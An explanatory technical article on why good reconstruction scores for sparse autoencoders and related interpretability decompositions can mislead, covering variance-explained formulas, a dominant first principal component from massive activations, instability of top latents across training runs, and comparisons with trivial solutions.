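# Why a good reconstruction score can mislead about an interpretability decomposition

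## What a decomposition claims and what a reconstruction score measures

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Much of this work begins with a decomposition, which rewrites the network's hard-to-read internal activity as a sum of many simpler parts that researchers hope a person can understand one at a time. To judge a decomposition, researchers usually add the parts back together and measure how close the total is to the original activity. The result is a reconstruction score, usually mean squared error or variance explained. A decomposition can have an excellent reconstruction score even if nobody can understand its parts, or if the parts play no role in what the network does.

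### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, which is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that interpretability researchers often study, each activation has 2,304 numbers.

In some parts of a network each number is the output of one neuron, but trying to work out what each neuron responds to mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

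One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap slightly, but this does limited harm as long as only a few properties are present at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one property only and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron.

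If properties do correspond to directions, an activation is a sum of the directions for whatever is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". They also keep two words apart that older papers run together. A feature is a property the network itself represents, while a latent is a unit of the decomposition, which may or may not match a feature. Written out, a decomposition says that

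$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $z_i$ is that latent's strength on this token. The set of all the directions is the dictionary. For any one token nearly all the $z_i$ should be zero.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues hoped that a set of directions that rebuilds every activation from a few of its members might turn out to be the network's own features. Sparsity is essential because dictionaries typically have many more directions than the activation has numbers, so without it there would be infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum.

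### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for finding such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It works in three steps. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset, which gives one provisional strength per latent. A sparsity rule then sets most of these strengths to zero. Finally, a decoder multiplies each surviving strength by its latent's direction and adds up the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to lower a loss of the form

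$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, $S(z)$ is a penalty on using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

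SAEs differ mainly in their sparsity rule. The original design uses a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, and sets $S(z)$ to the L1 norm, which is the sum of the strengths. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 norm does have a slope, but it penalises strong latents as well as numerous ones, so strengths come out too low, an effect known as shrinkage. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would also cut the L1 penalty without changing anything else, so researchers usually fix each direction's length at one.

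TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens had a single latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch. Both designs add a small term to the loss to revive latents that have stopped firing.

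JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Below the threshold the strength becomes zero, and above it the strength passes through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain the benefit with the example of a latent whose provisional strength is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them but also lowers the strength whenever the feature is present. A separate threshold removes them without lowering the strengths that pass it. Their penalty counts active latents directly. Because that count has no useful slope for training, they estimate one from strengths close to a threshold.

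A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a different vector. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which takes in a token's vector and outputs another. An SAE reconstructs the same vector it reads, while a transcoder reads the vector that enters the MLP and predicts the vector that leaves it. The transcoder also uses a few active latents, and its loss is the squared error of its prediction plus a sparsity penalty. According to Barez and colleagues, transcoders are appealing because their latents can explain the transformation itself. This is a more ambitious claim than saying that a vector is roughly the sum of certain directions, but researchers usually report the same kind of squared error with it.

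### Mean squared error, variance explained and L0

Three quantities turn up in nearly every SAE paper. For $N$ tokens, with $\bar{x}$ the average activation,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$$

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \#\{i : z_{t,i} > 0\}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) depends on how large the activations are. Variance explained removes that dependence by comparing the MSE with the error from always guessing the average activation. Guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) defines variance explained this way, but other versions exist and can give different values. Gao and colleagues report one minus this score, which is the MSE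 divided by the error of the average guess and is also known as the fraction of variance unexplained. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

A toy case shows how the three behave. Each activation has three numbers, and the SAE has no decoder offset and two latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The data are two tokens.

The activation of token A is $(5, 4, 1)$. The encoder gives strengths 2 and 5, so the reconstruction is $2d_1 + 5d_2 = (5, 4, 0)$ and the squared error is 1. The activation of token B is $(3, 0, -1)$. The encoder gives strengths 3 and 0, so the reconstruction is $3d_1 = (3, 0, 0)$ and the squared error is again 1.

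The MSE is therefore 1, and L0 is 1.5. The average activation is $(4, 2, 0)$, which is at a squared distance of 6 from each token, so variance explained is $1 - 1/6$, or about 83%. Despite this respectable score, the reconstruction loses the third number entirely. If a later layer depended on the sign of that number, the reconstruction would be useless to it.

Replacing $d_2$ with $(0, 1, 0)$ gives exactly the same reconstructions if the strengths are 5 and 4 for token A, and 3 and 0 for token B. MSE, variance explained and L0 are all unchanged. But latent 1 was stronger on token B with the old dictionary (3 against 2), and is stronger on token A with the new one (5 against 3), so someone trying to interpret it would start from a different token in each case. The L1 penalty is lower for the old dictionary because its strengths add up to less, but a smaller total is no evidence that the network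 is built that way.

### Four claims that people run together

A researcher who presents a decomposition as an explanation is usually making four claims at once:

- the reconstruction is close to the original activation;
- few latents are active on any one token;
- a person can understand what each latent stands for;
- the network itself uses these parts.

MSE and variance explained measure how close the reconstruction is to the original activations, and L0 measures sparsity, but only as an average. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with a low L0 still contain a few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and that these tend to be harder to interpret. These latents made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 latents.

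Judging whether a person can understand a latent takes a different sort of evidence. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to represent Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which its strength was above 5. To find out whether the model used the latent, they subtracted its contribution from the activation and ran the rest of the model, which then predicted Arabic text less well. They tested this separately because an SAE learns only from activations, which reflect the input text, so a latent could in principle capture a pattern in the text that the model never uses.

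*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes similar distinctions. It treats recovery of the true structure, readability of the latents, faithfulness to the network's own computation and practical usefulness as separate outcomes, each with its own tests. For instance, a latent can be useful for steering a model's behaviour even when the explanation of its role in the network is wrong.

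The training loss measures only how close $\hat{x}$ is to $x$ and how sparse $z$ is. No term depends on whether anyone can describe a latent or on what later layers do with the activation. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with infinitely many latents, one of them active per token, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector. It would score better than any real SAE on both closeness and sparsity, but it would be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

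One argument is that if a decomposition is sparse and reconstructs closely, its other claims should hold too. Korznikov and colleagues state the reasoning in order to test it. If only a few latents may be active, any direction that is slightly off should hurt the reconstruction badly, so a good score under a tight limit suggests that the directions are right. The argument has some support from classical dictionary learning, where Barez and colleagues note that the true dictionary is recoverable when its directions are close enough to perpendicular. They add that the directions in large language models probably overlap too much for that condition to hold. The guarantee may therefore not apply where people would most like to use it, and whether the argument works anyway has to be tested by experiment.

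### Why researchers plot sparsity against reconstruction

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model to check an SAE's dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work. They tried the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data together, but SAEs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than sparser ones, and the scores did not generally track how readable the latents seemed. They settled for a combination of manual inspection, counts of how often latents fire, reconstruction loss and experiments on artificial data.

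Reconstruction error and L0, by contrast, need no labels or human judgement. Neither means much alone, because for a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents usually means a worse reconstruction. Researchers therefore usually train several SAEs at different sparsity levels and plot L0 against MSE or variance explained. If one method's curve shows a better reconstruction at every L0, they count that method as an improvement. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, report that this trade-off came to dominate the development of new designs, and they call the curve "necessary but not sufficient".

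Most researchers who used these plots knew their limits. Gao and colleagues said that a better curve was not the end goal and added other measures of quality. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used human raters and a language model to assess how interpretable their latents were. Bussmann and colleagues did not assess interpretability, but inferred from their method's similarity to TopK that it would not decline. Ranking SAEs by these plots also assumes that, at a given L0, the SAE with the lower error has the more accurate latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this can be false, with cases in which an incorrect dictionary has lower error than the correct one at the same L0.

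A poor reconstruction score is still informative, since it means that much of the activation is missing from the decomposition. A good score is a reason to go on to further checks, roughly in this order:

1. Compute the score properly, with a stated formula and a stated set of tokens.
2. Compare it with the scores of trivial solutions that explain nothing.
3. Run the model on the reconstruction, and compare the damage with that from random noise of the same size.
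4. Compare the decomposition with random dictionaries, untrained networks and a second training run.
5. Try the method on artificial data whose true features are known.
6. Test whether the network reaches its output by the steps that the decomposition describes.
7. Report the score together with the results of these checks.

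## Computing variance explained: which formula, which tokens, which directions

"Variance explained" can refer to several calculations, which can give very different results for the same SAE. The formula and the choice of tokens both affect the score, but a larger distortion comes from a single direction that holds nearly all the variance in the middle layers of many language models. An SAE can score above 99.9% by reconstructing that direction and still miss a third of the remaining variance.

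### Pooling the errors or averaging the ratios

The definition of variance explained given earlier adds up over all tokens before dividing. Some software divides for each token first and then averages the ratios. Written as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the two versions are

$$\text{pooled FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2} \qquad\quad \text{averaged FVU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

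Suppose token A is at a squared distance of 10,000 from the average and has a squared error of 10, while token B is at a squared distance of 100 and has a squared error of 50. The pooled FVU is 60/10,100, or 0.6%. The per-token ratios are 0.1% and 50%, which average to 25%. The SAE therefore explains 99.4% of the variance under the pooled formula but 75% under the per-token average.

The pooled version is a true fraction of the variance. But token A accounts for 99% of that variance, so the bad reconstruction of token B barely affects the score. The averaged version gives both tokens equal weight, but it is no longer a fraction of the variance. Also, a token whose activation is very close to the average has a denominator near zero, so its ratio can be enormous. A third version computes a separate FVU for each number in the activation and averages those. That score depends on the choice of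 axes, so rotating the activations and reconstructions together would change it.

StefanHex, an interpretability researcher who posts on LessWrong, drew attention to the problem after comparing pooled scores with SAEBench scores and getting nonsensical results. At the time, SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for training and evaluating SAEs, both used the averaged version, computing the ratios first and then taking their mean. StefanHex considers the pooled version the sensible one and was discussing with SAEBench's developers whether to correct the formula or offer both. The formula may therefore differ between versions, so it is best to check the code that produced an "explained variance" score from either library before quoting it.

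The choice of formula may not matter much for ranking SAEs at one layer. StefanHex found the two versions roughly proportional across a range of SAEs, although the ratio between them differed from layer to layer. Comparing a figure from one version with a figure from the other can mislead, however. StefanHex's figure for k-means clustering, a much simpler method, fell from as much as 90% to between 72% and 87%, mainly because of a corrected formula. The two versions also should not stay proportional if an SAE does systematically better on tokens far from the average, as in the example of tokens A and B.

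### Centring and normalisation

Both formulas measure distance from the average activation, so the calculation has to subtract that average first, a step called centring. Leaving it out makes the denominator larger and raises the score. In the toy case from the previous section, the tokens were $(5, 4, 1)$ and $(3, 0, -1)$ and the score was 83%. Without centring, distances are measured from zero, so the total squared distance rises from 12 to 52 and the same reconstruction scores 96%.

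Even a pooled and centred score measures error relative to the variance of the activations, which differs between models. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, reports scores of 0.961 for an SAE on Pythia-410M and 0.807 for one on Pythia-70M. But the SAE on the larger model has the larger absolute error, because variance per token is about 18 times as high there. Missing 3.9% of that variance produces more than three times the squared error of missing 19.3% in the smaller model.

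Some researchers also normalise each activation before passing it to the SAE. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, for example, subtract the mean of each activation's entries and then divide the result by its length. A very long activation then counts for no more than a short one, which removes most of the imbalance between tokens A and B. But the score then measures how well the SAE reconstructs the rescaled vectors rather than the original ones the model uses, so it is not directly comparable with a score computed on raw activations.

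### One direction with nearly all the variance

Tokens like A are common in real models. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers write these values, which are largely the same whatever the text is about. They are connected to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention.

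The large values always fall in the same few places, so they stretch the cloud of activations along one direction. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction in which data vary most. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models and found values from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This concentration of variance results from training. In trained Pythia-160M, PC1's share rises from 5% at the input to 93% a few layers later, while in untrained copies it stays at about 4 to 5% in every layer.

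To find out how this affects the score, they split the reconstruction error in two. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. Any error vector is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance splits in the same way, with a share $w_1$ along PC1 and $1 - w_1$ elsewhere. Dividing each part of the error by the matching part of the variance gives

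$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where the content FVU is the fraction missed outside PC1. The SAEs in this experiment rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error lying along it. The first term is therefore close to zero, and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

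For GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.970 and the SAEs explain 99.6% of the variance. Dividing the unexplained fraction, 0.004, by $1 - w_1 = 0.030$ gives a content error of about 13%. More exact figures from held-out text, an FVU of 0.00443 and a $w_1$ of 0.9685, give 14.1%, which agrees with the value Delisle and Tan measured directly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the content, so the total FVU understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

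All the SAEs here are TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Delisle and Tan trained them on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and tested them on 200,000 other tokens.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
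| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs have the best total score but miss the most content. The Pythia-70M SAEs rank seventh of nine by the usual score but first by content.

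PC1 has most of the variance and also matters to the model, which is an argument for letting it dominate the score. When Delisle and Tan set every token's PC1 component to its average value, prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen. When they used the average for each token position instead, loss returned almost exactly to normal in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but only fell to 4.44 in Qwen. So in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all that later layers need from PC1 depends on a token's position rather than on which token it is.

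They also trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight models to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. The classifiers were right 38 to 40% of the time on average when given PC1 alone, and 79 to 86% when given the full activation. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed this accuracy by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Most researchers who train an SAE are looking for this kind of information, so "content" is a reasonable name for what lies outside PC1.

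Within a single layer, the distortion does not usually change which SAE scores higher. If two SAEs both reconstruct PC1 well and are tested on the same tokens, the same factor $1/(1 - w_1)$ applies to both. But the distortion can make the difference between them look negligible. A better SAE for Qwen, described below, raises variance explained only from 99.963% to 99.976%, even though the missed content falls from 33% to 22%.

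### Which tokens count

Since massive activations occur on only a few tokens, the score depends heavily on how many of those tokens are in the test set. Delisle and Tan show this with a public SAE for Pythia-160M. They cut text into pieces of different lengths and ran the model on each piece separately. Shorter pieces produce more first positions and therefore more massive activations.

The SAE explained 97.6% of the variance on pieces of 128 tokens, 93.7% on pieces of 512, and 88.1% on pieces of 2,049. The share of missed content fell only slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. A reader who saw only the variance figures would conclude that the SAE works badly on long texts.

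Leaving out the first position of every piece works for some models. It lowers PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share only drops from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%, because those models also have massive activations at later positions. For Gemma-2-2B the important step is to leave out special tokens, such as the marker that many models expect at the start of a text. This lowers PC1's share from 77% to 15%.

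Excluding the first token can also fail to fix the problem, depending on how the text enters the model. If Llama-3.1-8B gets no start marker, PC1 still has 91% of the variance after the first position is excluded. Researchers who exclude the first token therefore also need to measure $w_1$ on the remaining tokens.

### Different runs rebuild the direction from different latents

A dominant direction also makes it harder to find the most important latents. A common method is to set one latent's activation to zero at a time, run the rest of the model on the altered reconstruction, and rank the latents by how much the prediction loss rises. One would expect the top-ranked latents to be the most reliable, and to appear again if the SAE were retrained.

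Delisle and Tan found the opposite. They trained several SAEs per model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They counted a latent as shared between two runs if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in the other run. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones were. The results were similar in four other models (Qwen-2.5-7B and three from the Pythia family). But in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 were shared.

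For example, suppose a token's activation is 60 along PC1 and 0 along a second direction. A single latent that points along PC1 reconstructs it with a strength of 60. Two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ reconstruct it equally well with a strength of 50 each, because their contributions, $(30, 40)$ and $(30, -40)$, add up to $(60, 0)$.

The second direction can be any direction at right angles to PC1, so there are infinitely many such pairs. Training a TopK SAE with 64 active latents per token doesn't favor one pair over another, or a pair over the single latent. If a second run learns a pair with a different second direction, its latents have a cosine of only 0.36 with those of the first run, and the method counts them as unshared.

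The example also shows why these latents look so important. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves $(30, 40)$, so the token loses half of its PC1 component and gains 40 units in a direction where it had none. To test which change raises the loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the rise in loss, which means the ranking had mostly picked out latents whose removal breaks a cancellation.

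They call these latents tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the dictionary, and runs shared at most 2.6% of a model's tiles. Some dictionaries also contained a latent that points almost straight along PC1, and when there was one, it appeared in every run.

If this explanation is right, a penalty on the size of the strengths should help, because the single latent needs a total strength of 60 and the pair needs 100. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and content error changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs, which already have an L1 penalty, shared at least 95% of their top 50 in every model. BatchTopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs with thresholds set by a schedule had the same problem as TopK SAEs.

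With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, so the penalty did not work by reducing each direction to one latent. These latents still made up most of the top 50, but different runs now mostly agreed on them. The penalty is also sensitive to training details. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training, the same penalty left almost no latents active, and the SAE explained none of the content.

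Two SAEs can therefore have the same variance explained, content error and L0, yet share almost none of their most important latents. A researcher who traces a circuit from one SAE's list of top latents may be studying an accident of one training run. The overlap also depends on how the latents are ranked. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's strength with other values it typically takes when active, instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 latents were shared in GPT-2, but still only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

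### Removing the direction before training

The repair that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, is to take PC1 out of the SAE's job altogether. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation and find PC1 from the training activations.
2. Remove each activation's PC1 component.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. When running the model on a reconstruction, add the original PC1 component and the average back in.

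The language model still receives the large values it relies on, and the SAE can use its latents for the rest. In the seven models whose most important latents had recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole, sharing among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Content error fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Using the reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss, and this increase shrank by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6% to 11% in the others. Bypass carries one extra number per token, so part of the gain could come from a larger budget. When Bypass used 63 latents plus the PC1 component, to match the standard SAE's 64 latents, Qwen retained 99% of its improvement in content error, and the three other models tested this way retained 68% to 80%.

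Qwen probably gains so much because its standard SAE uses many of its latents on directions at least slightly aligned with PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all use about 63 of their 64 latents this way. These tokens make up less than 3% of the text but account for about two thirds of Qwen's reduction in error outside PC1, 47% of Pythia's and 16% of GPT-2's. On ordinary tokens, GPT-2's SAE uses about 3 latents this way and Pythia's about 1, but Qwen's uses 27, which leaves only 37 for everything else.

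Bypass does not solve several problems. Even with it, the SAEs miss between 11% and 28% of the content, although they do better than principal components with the same budget. The share of the whole dictionary that recurs between runs hardly changes in most models. Classifiers built on 20 latents are no more accurate, and the difference averages less than one percentage point in every model. When one language model described the top latents and a second used the descriptions to predict where each latent fires, bypass improved the results for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models but worsened them for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Bypass also passes PC1 to the model unexplained, so the decomposition no longer covers that part of the activation.

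For an SAE that already exists, it takes less work to keep the dictionary and drop from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of latents, and the 50 most important of the remainder are shared at rates of 77.5 to 96%. In one test, Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and edited them to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B with the standard ranking, but with the filtered ranking it worked 9% of the time in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B. Filtering improves only the ranking, so the reconstruction and its score stay the same.

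### Released dictionaries and a vision model

Many researchers download SAEs instead of training their own. Delisle and Tan tested several public collections by dividing the content FVU by the total FVU. A ratio of 1 means the usual score accurately reflects how well the SAE reconstructs the content.

OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 have a ratio of 1.03 in the normalised space in which they operate, but 10.9 in GPT-2's original activation space. The ratio is also close to 1 for Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. It is close to 1 for most of Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models, because the test leaves out start markers. But in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B the ratio is 1.56, and one SAE there misses 18% of the total variance and 28% of the content.

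Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, has a median ratio of 2.1 on the 1-billion-parameter model tested. One of its SAEs explains 83% of the variance but misses 36% of the content.

Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, has a median ratio of 98.8 on unfiltered text. Its developers removed activations of extreme length from the training data but didn't report the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. In the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. In a late layer, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and the ratio stayed near 4.

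One of the middle-layer SAEs shows how misleading the unfiltered score can be. On all tokens it explains 77% of the variance, but its error outside PC1 is about 21 times the content variance. Excluding the longest 0.8% of activations lowers the score to 67%, even though the reconstruction of the remaining tokens is much better and misses 34% of the content.

An SAE trained on filtered activations may reconstruct poorly if someone later uses it on every token. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE this way, and it did as well as a standard SAE on ordinary tokens. On the full text, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, far worse than always guessing the average, and the model's loss when running on the reconstruction was 5.32 instead of 4.11. A filtered score is valid only for the tokens that were kept.

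The problem also occurs in DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches and gives each patch an activation. In the middle layer that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 has 96% of the variance, and their SAEs explained 98.7% of the total variance while missing 34% of the content. Bypass reduced the missed content only to 33%.

A version of DINOv2 trained with registers, which are extra tokens that can hold the model's large values, has only 4% of its patch variance along PC1, so its total and content scores nearly agree. The SAEs explained just 57% of the total variance in this version, so comparing the two models by total score would suggest that registers make the activations far harder to reconstruct. The content scores are closer, with the SAEs missing 34% of the content variance without registers and 44% with them.

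Some layers don't have this problem. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 11% of the variance, different runs already agree on 96% of the top 50 latents, and the bypass brings no improvement. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B have little of the problem once the first token position is excluded, as long as Llama's input begins with its usual start token.

### What to compute

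A usable score needs a pooled and centred formula, a statement of whether the activations are raw or normalised, and a description of the test tokens, including the length of the text pieces and any exclusions. Beyond that, the extra work is small:

- Find PC1 from centred training activations and measure its share $w_1$ on the test tokens.
- Remove the PC1 component from both the errors and the centred activations, and compute the FVU again. This is the content FVU.
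- Repeat both steps without first positions, special tokens and unusually long activations, and give the share of tokens removed.

A reconstruction score is suspicious if it exceeds 99% in a middle layer with only a few dozen active latents, if it changes a lot with the length of the text pieces, or if the pooled and averaged formulas give very different values.

A reader who knows only a published SAE's score can estimate how much content it misses by measuring $w_1$ on the model and dividing the unexplained fraction of variance by $1 - w_1$. If a paper reports 99% and $w_1$ is 0.95, the SAE probably misses about 20% of the content. This shortcut assumes that the SAE reconstructs PC1 well, which is not always true. For one early-layer Qwen Scope SAE on unfiltered text, the shortcut predicts a ratio of about 345, but the measured ratio is 175.

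## Comparing with trivial solutions: identity, principal components and clusters

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly without adding anything to a researcher's understanding of the model. To show that an SAE has found more than a trivial solution, researchers compare its reconstruction score with those of much simpler methods, ideally at the same number of active latents.

### A perfect score from the coordinate axes

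The identity map outputs its input unchanged, so its MSE is 0 and it explains 100% of the variance. In two dimensions, it amounts to the decomposition

$$x = x_1\,(1, 0) + x_2\,(0, 1)$$

The strengths here can be negative, which an SAE with a ReLU does not allow. Using two latents per axis gets round this. The four directions are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the strengths are

$$z = \big(\text{ReLU}(x_1),\ \text{ReLU}(-x_1),\ \text{ReLU}(x_2),\ \text{ReLU}(-x_2)\big)$$

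For the activation $(3, -2)$, the strengths are 3, 0, 0 and 2, and the reconstruction is $3\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,-1) = (3,-2)$. One latent in each pair is active unless that coordinate is zero, so L0 is 2, the dimension of the activation. The same construction works for activations of any dimension. For Gemma-2-2B, it has 4,608 latents and an L0 of 2,304.

The axes can also be rotated. If the directions are $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(0.8, -0.6)$ and their opposites, the same activation has strengths 0.2 and 3.6, and the reconstruction is again exact. Every rotation gives a dictionary that reconstructs perfectly, so a perfect score is no evidence for any particular set of directions.

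SAEBench includes a dictionary of this kind in all its charts. Karvonen and colleagues fitted a principal component analysis (PCA) to 200 million activations and treated every component as a latent. The reconstruction is perfect, and L0 is about equal to the dimension of the activations.

Only L0 reveals these solutions. An SAE limited to 64 active latents can't copy a 2,304-dimensional activation, but one trained with a weak sparsity penalty can nearly do so, and its variance explained will look better the closer it gets to copying.

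### The same trap in weight decompositions

Some researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in which each component is a full set of weights and the components should sum to the original network's weights. A single component equal to the whole network meets this requirement exactly. It also reproduces every output, and since it is the only component active on any input, requiring few active components doesn't exclude it either.

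What does exclude it is a charge for complexity. APD's idealised loss counts the bits needed to describe the active components. If there are $C$ components, each active one costs $\log_2 C$ to name, plus $\alpha$ for each rank of its matrices. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, and higher ranks combine several such matrices.)

Suppose a network has two rank-one mechanisms that it never uses on the same input. On any input that uses one of them, separate components add $\log_2 C + \alpha$ to the loss, while a merged component adds $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$, so keeping them separate gives a lower loss. If the network always used both together, separate components would add $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$, and merging would give the lower loss. With $\alpha = 0$, splitting never lowers the loss, and Braun and colleagues note that the method would return the original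 network. Because rank changes in jumps, they train with a smooth penalty on the matrices' singular values instead.

They also describe a less obvious trivial solution. It starts with a set of expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but built in a completely different way. One last component equals the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The components then add up to the original weights, and one expert is enough for any input, but none of the components has to be related to how the original network works.

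To rule this out, they require that inactive components can be removed partly and in any combination without changing the output. The experts fail this test. If the last component is switched on alongside only the expert that handles the input, nothing cancels the last component's large leftover weights, and the output will generally be wrong.

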